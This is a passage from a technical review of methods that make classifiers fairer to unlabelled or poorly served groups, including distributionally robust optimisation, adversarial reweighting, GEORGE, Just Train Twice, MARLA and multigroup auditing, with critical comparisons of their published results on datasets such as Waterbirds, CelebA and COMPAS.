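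The protection against noise comes from keeping the adversary simple. In the experiments it was linear, so its score before the final squashing step is the sum of a feature part and a label part. Suppose half the applicants for a loan look reliable and half look risky, and clerks record a few outcomes wrongly in each half. The wrong labels are mostly ones that do not match the features, such as a recorded default for a reliable-looking applicant. Because each score is a sum, the scores of the two mismatched combinations add up to the same total as those of the two matched ones. The adversary therefore cannot score both mismatched combinations above both matched ones, so it cannot single out the errors.

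This argument does not hold if the clerks err in only one direction, for instance by recording repaid loans as defaults, because a linear adversary can then single out the affected combination. Lahoti and colleagues also warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers.

They tested the method on UCI Adult, law-school records and COMPAS, after removing race and sex from the features. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tuned every method for overall AUC without group labels. They also ran DRO with its threshold tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend, which gave lower scores than those shown here.

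| Dataset | ERM, overall / worst group | DRO, overall / worst group | Adversarial reweighting, overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.907 / 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.823 / 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 / 0.674 | 0.699 / 0.616 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting improved on ERM by about one point on Adult and the law-school data, but on COMPAS the worst group did slightly worse. The largest improvement was for the smallest group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On Adult and the law-school data, though not on COMPAS, adversarial reweighting also beat a method that knew the groups and weighted each one by the inverse of its size.

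Lahoti and colleagues attribute this pattern to how well the data predict group membership. A linear model could predict race from the features and label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on the law-school data, but only 61% on COMPAS. But about 86% of people in Adult are white, so a model that always guessed "white" would do almost as well there. Part of the gain may instead come from correcting an imbalance between labels. Only 23% of people in Adult have the high-income label, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner classified correctly.

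Adversarial reweighting did not clearly beat DRO in the direct test of label noise. On Adult, the researchers flipped a growing share of the training labels at random and measured AUC for women on clean test data. With DRO's size floor at 20%, the two methods performed almost identically as long as fewer than 20% of labels were wrong. Above 20%, DRO's performance fell sharply, but adversarial reweighting also got worse as the noise grew. The main practical case for adversarial reweighting is therefore that it does little harm when it fails to help, while DRO did more harm on these datasets.

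### Averaging out noise among similar inputs

Marginal DRO, which restricts groups to those that the features define, replaces each loss with the expected loss at that input. Duchi and colleagues estimate this from one outcome per person by assuming that similar inputs have similar expected losses. For the version they recommend, which sets p = 2 in the bound discussed earlier, the training objective is in essence

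minimise over h, η and B ≥ 0: (1/α) × { √( average over i of (ℓ_i − t_i − η)+² ) + (c/n²) × the sum over i and j of B_ij × ‖x_i − x_j‖ } + η

t_i = (1/n) × the sum over j of (B_ij − B_ji)

B_ij is the amount of loss the method moves from example i to example j, and t_i is the net amount that leaves example i. Moving loss incurs a penalty equal to the distance between the two inputs multiplied by a constant c. A mislabelled example surrounded by well-predicted neighbours can pass most of its loss to them with little penalty. Members of a group that the model predicts poorly have neighbours with equally high losses, so moving loss among them achieves nothing, and the penalty for moving it to distant inputs is too large.

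In the worked example, if the mislabelled examples look like the rest of the majority, full averaging gives every majority example a loss of about 0.21. The minority's loss stays at 0.92, so the minority becomes the worst group. The constant c controls the amount of averaging. If c is zero, moving loss carries no penalty and the method becomes ERM. If c is very large, no loss moves and the method becomes ordinary DRO, which puts high weight on the mislabelled examples.

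The assumption fails when errors cluster. If one clinic miscodes the same kind of patient every time, that patient's neighbours also have wrong labels, so averaging leaves the loss high. The size of B is another limitation, since it has an entry for every pair of examples, or 100 million entries for 10,000 people.

Duchi and colleagues tested the estimator on three real tasks. The first was lexical similarity, in which a model predicts how similar people consider two words. Thirteen annotators had rated each pair from 0 to 10, and the training set contained 1,989 individual ratings. The researchers judged the models against the average rating for each pair, which removes most of the annotators' noise. All methods had a low average error, but ERM's predictions were nearly random on about 5% of the test pairs. Ordinary DRO cut the error on those pairs by almost half, and marginal DRO reduced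 it further. The repeated ratings also helped the researchers choose c, but most developers would not have such ratings.

They trained linear models to predict wine quality from the chemical measurements of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. For values of c from 0.1 to 300, marginal DRO had a lower error than ERM and ordinary DRO on the white wines as a whole and on worst-served shares of every size they tried. This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't cover it because white wines are not a subgroup of red ones.

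The recidivism task used COMPAS again. The researchers split the test data into two groups in seven ways, such as Black and non-Black or young and not young, and recorded the error rate of the group with the higher error in each split. They averaged these rates over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table shows ERM's error and how many percentage points each form of DRO added or removed.

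| Split | ERM error | Ordinary DRO (p = 2) | Marginal DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 44.6% | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Old | 37.7% | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Black | 37.7% | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +9.0 | −1.8 |

Averaging removed the damage that ordinary DRO did and produced small gains on six of the seven splits. The exception was the split by youth, where the error was already highest, so marginal DRO did no better than ERM by the worst-group criterion across all seven splits. The paper's text reports its largest reduction, 3%, for young against old, but the results table shows a slight increase there and its largest reduction, 2.6 points, under "other race".

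### Limiting how far the averages can move

SPECTRE replaces the size floor with a different restriction on the worst case. Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, start from a list of features Φ_1, Φ_2 and so on, each calculated from an input and its label. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution under which the average of each feature stays close to its average in the training data:

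| average of Φ_j under the distribution − average of Φ_j in the training data | ≤ λ₀ × s_j / √N

Here s_j is the standard deviation of the feature and N is the number of training examples. Since s_j/√N is the standard error of the average, λ₀ is the number of standard errors each average may move.

The features are sines and cosines of random weighted sums of the inputs, with a separate set for each label. A second setting, σ, controls their frequency. Low frequencies capture broad patterns, while high frequencies pick up fine detail, much of it noise. In a simulation with a 10% minority, the boundary suited only the majority when frequencies were very low and followed individual points when they were very high. The developer tries ten values of each setting and chooses among them without group labels, for instance by accuracy on held-out data.

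This restriction limits the influence of a few strange examples, because a distribution that put most of its weight on them would shift many averages. It also allows training with 0-1 loss. The earlier result that DRO with 0-1 loss reduces to ERM applies to uncertainty sets that limit only how much weight the examples gain. SPECTRE's worst case must also preserve the averages, so it cannot simply put more weight on the model's mistakes wherever they occur.

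This gives minorities a much weaker guarantee. With 10,000 examples and λ₀ = 0.3, the worst case can raise the share of examples with a given on-off feature only from 10% to 10.09%, whereas a size floor of 10% would let it consist entirely of such examples. SPECTRE's uncertainty set therefore need not contain the distribution of any minority group, and its objective, unlike CVaR, is not an upper bound on every large group's risk. Barrainkua and colleagues derive bounds on the error of a given group, but calculating them requires group labels for part of the data. Much of the benefit probably comes from regularisation, since λ₀ adds a penalty on the size of the parameters in an equivalent form of the worst-case problem.

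The main experiments use 2018 census survey data from 20 randomly chosen US states for each comparison. One task was to predict whether a person has a job, and the other was to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups were defined by race alone or by race and gender. SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy across the states and the smallest spread, even compared with methods that used group labels. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had the highest overall accuracy. The paper reports that SPECTRE improved on XGBoost's accuracy by up to 20–40% for the worst-served groups and lost 1–4% in overall accuracy. The table shows average accuracy, followed by accuracy for the worst racial group, on the employment task in three states.

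| Method | Connecticut | Louisiana | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.3% / 41.2% | 75.4% / 41.9% | 77.5% / 61.0% |
| XGBoost | 79.3% / 58.0% | 77.5% / 46.6% | 79.5% / 65.6% |
| Chi-square DRO | 52.3% / 13.4% | 50.5% / 25.1% | 50.0% / 38.5% |
| Adversarial reweighting | 75.8% / 35.0% | 75.1% / 31.7% | 76.0% / 51.7% |
| Group DRO with race labels | 74.2% / 54.1% | 73.7% / 21.0% | 74.0% / 49.1% |
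| SPECTRE, tuned for accuracy | 77.5% / 62.7% | 76.0% / 66.1% | 77.8% / 64.5% |
| People in the smallest group | 8 | 1 | 21 |

The last row affects how the others should be read, because the smallest racial group in Louisiana has only one member. Whenever that person is in the test set and a model misclassifies them, the model's worst-group accuracy is zero. Across the ten random splits, XGBoost's worst-group accuracy in Louisiana had a standard deviation of 26.6 points, against 2.2 for SPECTRE, so much of the 20-point gap may be due to a single person. In Michigan, where the smallest group is larger, SPECTRE tuned for accuracy was about a point below XGBoost. Chi-square DRO's average accuracy of around 50% suggests that its predictions had collapsed, which makes it a poor baseline.

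On COMPAS, SPECTRE's accuracy for the worst racial group was between 53.9% and 59.0%, depending on the tuning rule, which is below the 59.5% for logistic regression. When Barrainkua and colleagues trained the underlying classifier on each racial group separately, it still did poorly on most of them. Reweighting can't help a group whose outcomes the model can't predict from the available features.

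### Comparing training examples with a clean reference set

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, stopped using losses to choose the weights altogether. Their method, POTER, needs a validation set with correct labels and group labels, although the training set has no group labels. It relies on optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another. The steps are:

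1. Build a reference set from the validation examples, with most or all of the weight on minority groups such as waterbirds on land.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples. The cost is the squared distance between their features, which come from a network that has not been trained on the task.
3. For each training example, work out f_i, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
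4. Give the example a weight proportional to e^(−f_i/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal, and train the model once on the weighted data.

POTER resists noise because it compares each image with reference images, in this case real waterbirds on land. Suppose an image of a landbird on land is wrongly labelled "waterbird". A loss-based method raises the image's weight because its loss is high, whereas POTER lowers the weight because the image looks unlike the reference images. POTER also gives a low weight to a typical waterbird on water, because its background differs from those in the reference images.

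The problem is severe on Waterbirds because the minority is small. Flipping 10% of the training labels mislabels about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label. Jo and colleagues compared POTER with group DRO, which had group labels for the training data, and with KNN-RAD, an earlier method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

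| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Group DRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds, 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, 0% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, 10% | 66.9% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| CelebA, 30% | 54.8% | 70.2% | 78.2% |

Group DRO lost about 18 points on Waterbirds with only 10% noise, so knowing the groups is not enough to protect a method that sets its weights from losses.

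They then confined the errors to the minority groups. With 10% of the labels in those groups wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% wrong, it dropped to 7.5% and 63.7% respectively. When most of a group's labels are wrong, a mislabelled example's neighbours are more likely to share its wrong label than to have the correct one. At 60%, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

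These are the strongest results on label noise among the methods here, but they are due in large part to the clean validation set. For Waterbirds, that set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A developer with that many correctly labelled minority examples already knows which group needs protection. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a representative validation set and that they have not solved the case where the set has no examples of a group. They also offer no finite-sample guarantee for the trained classifier.

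### Whether a method can be fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues say that DORO shows it can. Without further assumptions, however, no algorithm can be both. Suppose 5% of a lender's past customers looked reliable on paper but have a recorded default. In one town, they are seasonal workers, whose pattern of income the lender never recorded. In another, they all repaid, and a clerk recorded the defaults by mistake. The two sets of records can be identical, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

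The weights can be kept from following noise when errors are clearly rarer than the smallest group worth protecting. If that group makes up 20% of the data and a developer trims 5%, at least three quarters of the group remains even if every trimmed example comes from it. This is also possible when errors are scattered at random and the group occupies a recognisable region of the features. Adversarial reweighting and marginal DRO address this second case, but the evidence that they help real groups is modest, with gains of one or two points on most tabular data.

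The problem remains open when label errors concentrate in the neglected group itself, as may happen when annotators understand a dialect poorly or doctors often misdiagnose a group of patients. POTER handles such errors only for groups that somebody has already identified. For unknown groups, the most useful extra information may come from asking experts to recheck the labels on a sample of the examples with the highest losses. This requires no list of groups and shows directly whether the weights are following label errors or a neglected group.

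## Guessing the groups first and then protecting them

The methods so far weight individual examples during training. A developer can instead guess the groups beforehand. In the first stage, the developer trains a reference model, usually by ERM, and uses its mistakes, confidence or internal features to guess which examples belong to a badly served group. In the second stage, the developer either trains a new model that protects the guessed groups or corrects the reference model.

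### What a good guess gains and a bad guess loses

In the earlier comparison, minimising CVaR selected model B over model A because B lowers the loss on the large group's hardest quarter from 0.8 to 0.6, even though it raises the small group's loss from 0.5 to 0.6.

A developer who correctly guesses the two real groups avoids this mistake. Under model A, the average loss is 0.2 on the large group and 0.5 on the small one. Model B's worst group loss is 0.6, so group DRO selects model A. Averaging over a group also dilutes the high losses of a few mislabelled examples.

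Suppose instead that the guess divides the population into two halves with the same mix of people. Both guessed groups then have the overall average loss, which is 0.26 under model A and 0.24 under model B. Group DRO therefore selects model B, whose worst loss over the guessed groups is 0.24, although the small group's loss is 0.6. CVaR's objective for the same model is 0.6, which is a valid upper limit on the loss of every group above the floor, whereas an objective based on guessed groups gives no such limit.

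Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, prove a weaker guarantee that depends on the quality of the guess:

worst real group's risk ≤ worst guessed group's risk + B × ρ

B is the largest possible loss. ρ is the largest distance between a real group and the guessed group most like it. The distance used is total variation, the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that any one set of examples makes up. In the bad guess above, members of the small group make up all of that real group but only 20% of each guessed one, so ρ is 0.8 and the limit is useless. Calculating ρ requires the true group labels, and Wang and colleagues did not estimate it in their experiments.

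### Clustering the network's features

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer predicts the label from these alone. If the network misclassifies 60% of one part of a class and 10% of another, the features of the two parts must be distributed differently, because 60% of one part and 10% of the other fall in the region where the network gets that class wrong. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the two parts should be to separate by their features.

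Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use this argument to motivate a method called GEORGE. It looks for subclasses, which are groups that each lie within a single labelled class:

1. Train a network by ERM and record the features of every example.
2. Compress the features to fewer dimensions and cluster the examples of each class separately. A score that favours compact, well-separated clusters sets their number.
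3. Divide the clusters further to find small ones, and discard divisions that appear spurious.
4. Train a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on validation data.

The third step is included because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are frequently the rare subclasses on which ERM performs poorly.

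Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a model trained on guessed subclasses approaches the lowest achievable worst-subclass loss as fast as group DRO does with true labels. With n training examples, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that each subclass has its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space the developer can access. It also assumes that the parameters are bounded and that the loss and model change smoothly.

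The proof does not need to assign each example to one subclass. For each subclass c, it gives every example in the same class the weight

w(x, c) = p(x | subclass c) / p(x | the class that contains c)

The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the subclass's loss. If a subclass makes up 10% of its class, an example that certainly belongs to it has a weight of 10, and one with a 50% chance of belonging has a weight of 5. The Gaussian assumption removes the ambiguity discussed earlier, in which identical data could come from different groups. In the experiments, however, GEORGE clusters learned features, which need not be Gaussian, and assigns each example to a single cluster. The theorem therefore does not cover the method as tested.

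The next table compares the clusters with the true subclasses. Precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in that cluster. The MNIST task is to tell digits below five from the rest, with 95% of the eights removed. The clusters reached at least the listed values in every run, except for the digit 8, where they did so in 80% of runs.

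| Dataset and subclass | Precision | Recall | Worst-subclass accuracy, ERM | Worst-subclass accuracy, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 19% | 91% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 54% | 74% | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, blond men | 14% | 88% | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| CelebA, blond men, with pretrained features | 93% | 68% | 40.3% | 87.3% |

The guesses on Waterbirds were poor in absolute terms. If only 19% of a cluster belongs to the group, ρ is 0.81, so the guarantee above cannot explain the improvement. The cluster still helped because waterbirds on land make up only 5% of their class, so giving the cluster more weight also gave them more weight.

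The paper's abstract reports a larger gain of up to 22 points, from a Waterbirds run in which rare subclasses were more common in the validation data than in the training data. This made it easier to choose a better version of the model, and GEORGE reached 83.3%, against 60.7% for ERM. In the original 2020 version, Sohoni and colleagues put the largest gain at 14 points.

GEORGE also found a subclass that was missing from the labels. In a dataset of skin lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the clusters also divided the images without a patch, and at least 77% of one cluster had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. The ERM model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Neither training on the clusters nor group DRO with the true labels changed the AUC on the biopsy cases much, so these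 lesions are probably hard to classify from the images.

### Giving more weight to the first model's mistakes

A simpler guess treats every example that the reference model misclassifies as a member of one badly served group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose the following algorithm:

1. Train a model by ERM for T steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
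3. Make a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set by ERM.

The developer has to choose T and λ. If λ is 1, the method is ordinary ERM. A larger λ gives the error set more influence.

The rates that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply an error set of roughly 258 images. The table shows its approximate make-up and the effect of setting λ to 20, a value chosen here for illustration.

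| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Original share of the data | Share with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 38% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 37% |

For example, the 49 waterbirds on land in the error set count 20 times each and the other 7 count once, so waterbirds on land make up 987 of about 9,700 images after reweighting. The reweighting lowers the share of images whose background matches the bird type from 95% to about 74%, so a model that relies on the background makes many more mistakes in training. With λ = 100, the share falls to about 61%.

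Over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background correctly indicates the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misses them because waterbirds are rare in the data, whatever the background. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so including them helps. When the researchers instead replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore works by changing how much weight each group gets in training, and it matters little which members of a group the first model got wrong.

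The table gives worst-group accuracy for all four datasets. Liu and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels, but only group DRO used group labels in training.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
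| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It did worst on MultiNLI, where it closed about half. The guess was also weakest there, with the worst group only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, compared with about 16 times on Waterbirds. The result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO.

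CVaR also gives extra weight to examples with high losses, but it selects them again at every step. As the model improves on waterbirds on land, they drop out of the selection, and the model's error on them can rise again. On Waterbirds, CVaR at times gave extra weight to as little as 20% of the worst group, while the fixed error set contained nearly 90% of it throughout training. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by updating the error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but 77.1% when they updated it every 10. They have no theory of why a fixed set works better, and the method has no guarantee for any group.

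### Correcting the outputs in a few directions

Both methods above train a second network from the start. MARLA, which Gourabathina and colleagues introduced, keeps the reference model and adjusts only its last layer, in a small number of directions associated with likely errors. It needs no group labels for this correction:

1. Train the reference model by ERM on 80% of the training data and keep the other 20% for the correction.
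2. For each example i in that 20%, find p_i, the probability the model gives to the true label, and calculate the weight μ_i below.
3. Find the k directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the weighted covariance matrix, and they form the columns of a matrix V_k.
4. Learn a small matrix A that minimises the weighted loss of the corrected model.

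The weights and the correction are:

μ_i = e^(γ(1 − p_i)) / (the sum over j of e^(γ(1 − p_j)))

corrected scores = f(x) + Aᵀ V_kᵀ e(x)

Here f(x) contains the reference model's score for each label, e(x) is the list of features, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour likely errors. With γ = 8, an example whose true label has a probability of 50% weighs about 47 times as much as one whose true label has 98%. A starts at zero, so the corrected model is initially identical to the reference model.

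MARLA has few numbers to learn because it is restricted to k directions. With two labels and k = 16, it learns 32 numbers. Retraining the last layer would change about 4,000, since an image network of the type used here has 2,048 features. On Waterbirds, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 82.0% when Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change. Using the same number of directions but choosing them without the weights gave 76.6%, and random directions gave 64.7%. Ordinary training took 25 minutes and the correction added about a minute and a half, while Just Train Twice took 76 minutes in total.

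A synthetic test examined how many directions the correction needs. The researchers created a majority group, whose label depends on one feature, and K minority groups, whose labels each depend on a different feature of their own. They trained the reference model on the majority alone, so it performed at chance level on every minority. They then applied MARLA to a mixture of all the groups without revealing who belonged to which:

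- With one minority group, a correction in one direction raised worst-group accuracy from about 50% to 80%. The labels are noisy, and no model could do better than about 81%.
- With four minority groups, accuracy rose until the correction had four directions and then levelled off.
- With eight, it continued to rise up to eight directions.

With fewer than K directions, the correction cannot fully use all the features that the minorities need. Directions chosen without the weights gave little or no improvement, however many were used, because they followed the majority's features and random variation. The test shows the mechanism clearly, but under favourable conditions. The reference model was confident and nearly always right about the majority and close to 50% on all the minorities, so low confidence identified the minorities almost perfectly.

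The accompanying theory gives two conditions for finding the right directions. The badly served examples must receive a higher weight than the others on average, and the features they share must stand out from other variation. Suppose these examples make up 5% of the data and each have ten times the weight of any other example. They then carry 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the total weight, which may be enough for their common features to dominate the leading directions.

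### Splitting the data in half and repairing the last layer

ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, guesses two groups from the network's features. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the features of each class to get a typical member, or prototype. It then gives every example a margin:

margin = similarity to its own class's prototype − similarity to the other class's prototype

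The half of the data with lower margins forms one guessed group, and the other half forms the second. Training continues with penalties that push the model to perform similarly on both groups. ProME saves several versions of the network during training, fits a new last layer to each on validation data with group labels, and keeps the best.

Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average across the three was 87.0%, 3.1 points above the best competitor with the same access to group labels. However, Wang and colleagues took the competitors' figures from papers with different experimental set-ups.

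These results are weak evidence that guessing the groups helps. Only 5% of Waterbirds training images have a background that conflicts with the bird type, so even if all of them fall into the low-margin half, they make up 10% of it. Across different ways of forming and using the guessed groups, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the new last layer was fitted. Afterwards, every variant scored between 90.3% and 91.6%, including the one without the penalties. Fitting the last layer to balanced training data instead of validation data cut accuracy from 92.5% to 73.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the labelled validation set, which has more waterbirds on land than the training set.

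Some other recent methods do not use such labels. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (2025) replaces the last layer with several classifiers that compare each input with different prototypes. In the comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues, it scored 91.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, slightly above MARLA, but was slightly behind on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. SAGE (2026) clusters features much as GEORGE does, then uses the clusters to generate artificial images of under-represented groups for training and for a balanced validation set. This could help when a group has too few real examples for extra weight to be useful, if the generated images are realistic.

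### When the guess fails

**The reference model makes no mistakes on its training data.** A large network can fit every training example, which leaves Just Train Twice with an empty error set. The usual remedy is to stop the first stage early. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but stopping much earlier or later lowered worst-group accuracy. MARLA avoids the problem by measuring confidence on examples that the reference model was not trained on.

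*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead looks for examples on which a fully trained model is unusually sensitive to changes in the input. Retraining with these guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contain. Giving a majority example extra weight does little harm, so missing a minority example is the worse error. The evidence comes from a single run on one dataset.

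These methods can fail when most of the reference model's mistakes come from label noise. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong, as in the earlier test of POTER, a reference model that relies on the background will misclassify nearly all the landbirds on land that are labelled "waterbird". In the error set, they will outnumber the genuine waterbirds on land by about seven to one. Just Train Twice would then train the second model to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds. Clustering may not prevent this, because the mislabelled landbirds look alike and could form their own cluster within the waterbird class, which group DRO would upweight because of its high loss.

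Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that MARLA is also vulnerable to noisy labels, but argue that its weights limit the influence of a few extreme examples because 1 − p_i cannot exceed 1. This is reasonable for their image data, where they use γ below 10, but for text they use values of 500 or more. At γ = 500, an example with a true-label probability of 1% weighs about 500 million times as much as one with 5%, so a handful of mislabelled comments could determine the correction.

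**The features do not separate the group.** With ERM features, GEORGE's best cluster for blond men in CelebA consisted mostly of other people. Features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, separated them far better and brought GEORGE close to the 89.3% that group DRO achieved with true group labels. But BiT features did worse than ERM features on the other datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues leave choosing between them automatically to future work. MARLA has the same limitation, since changing the last layer cannot add information the features lack.

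The problem is worse if a group is missing from the training data altogether. Without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, a model that used only the background would make no mistakes in training, and there would be no unusual examples to cluster. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) points out that if the task were to classify backgrounds, the labels and groups would be exactly the same, but the background would be the correct feature. A developer cannot tell from the first model's behaviour which feature is spurious, so they have to supply information about what the labels mean.

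## Covering a large class of overlapping groups

One approach is to cover every group that a simple rule on recorded features can describe, such as "women over 60 with diabetes" or any set of people that a small decision tree can pick out. This is a middle course between guessing the groups, which can miss the one that matters, and covering every group above a minimum size, which includes arbitrary collections of people. Nobody has to single out a group in advance, and one person can belong to thousands of them.

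The rules that define the groups have to be simple because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Learning theory measures the richness of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can include the younger of two people and leave out the older. When the VC dimension is low, a large sample gives accurate rates for all the groups at once. Adversarial reweighting with a linear adversary relies on a similar restriction.

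### How a model can pass on every attribute and fail a combination

Kearns and colleagues give an example in which half of a population is Black and half is white, and half of each group are men. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women, but no Black women or white men. It therefore accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, even though it rejects everyone in two of the four subgroups defined by race and gender together.

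Error rates can hide a combination in the same way:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| White | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who checks race and sex separately can find no difference even when Black women and white men get nine times as many wrong answers as everybody else. Group DRO over men, women, Black people and white people would not help in this case, because the four losses are equal and so the weights would not change.

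Kearns and colleagues found similar failures when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common fairness algorithms often met their targets for single attributes but treated groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

### Auditing as a search for the worst group

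With 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a trillion ways to choose which ones a group's members must have. The main obstacle is computing time, since the number of examples needed to estimate the rates for all these groups grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues define auditing as a search through the class for a group g that violates the condition

(share of g) × | acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate | ≤ γ

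or the same condition for false positive rates, with everything calculated among people whose right answer is negative. In the example, Black women make up 25% of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the product is 0.125. A group with the same gap but a share of 1% scores only 0.005, so a small group can pass the audit despite very unequal treatment.

This search is itself a learning problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from the attributes. In the example, the rule "reject Black women, accept everybody else" predicts 75% of the decisions, against 50% for guessing. For classifiers that accept half of all people, Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violating group and predicting the decisions are equivalent tasks. If a group in the class violates the condition, some rule in the class predicts the decisions better than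 chance. Conversely, if a rule beats chance, the group it describes or that group's complement has a product of at least half the rule's advantage. In the example, the advantage is 0.25 and the product is 0.125. A developer concerned with error rates can similarly train a simple model to predict which examples the main model gets wrong.

Auditing a class of groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the rules that define them. "Agnostic" means that perhaps no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. If some rule beats chance by a given margin, the learner must find one that beats chance by some, possibly smaller, margin. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for rules that combine yes-or-no attributes with "and" or compare a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off. Auditing for groups defined by such rules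 is therefore just as hard in the worst case.

Developers routinely train logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence between learning and auditing holds for each distribution separately, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset also audits well on it. If the audit finds a badly served group and fresh data confirm it, the problem is real. But a heuristic can miss such a group, so an audit that finds none doesn't guarantee that the model serves every group in the class well.

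Kearns and colleagues also use auditing in training, as a game between a learner that minimises error and an auditor that repeatedly finds the most unfairly treated group. On a communities and crime dataset, they used linear regression for both players and learned classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define. However, Rothblum and Yona (2021) warn in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* that as the class of groups grows, the only ways to equalise rates may be to make trivial predictions or to deliberately serve some groups worse. Multicalibration and multi-group learning avoid this problem because neither requires equality between groups.

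### Multicalibration

Suppose a model predicts the probability of an outcome, such as repaying a loan. It is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% probability repay. Calibration over a whole population, or over one protected group, is a weak guarantee. If half of a group will certainly repay and the other half certainly won't, a model that assigns 50% to everyone in the group is calibrated, but it greatly underestimates the probability for those who will repay.

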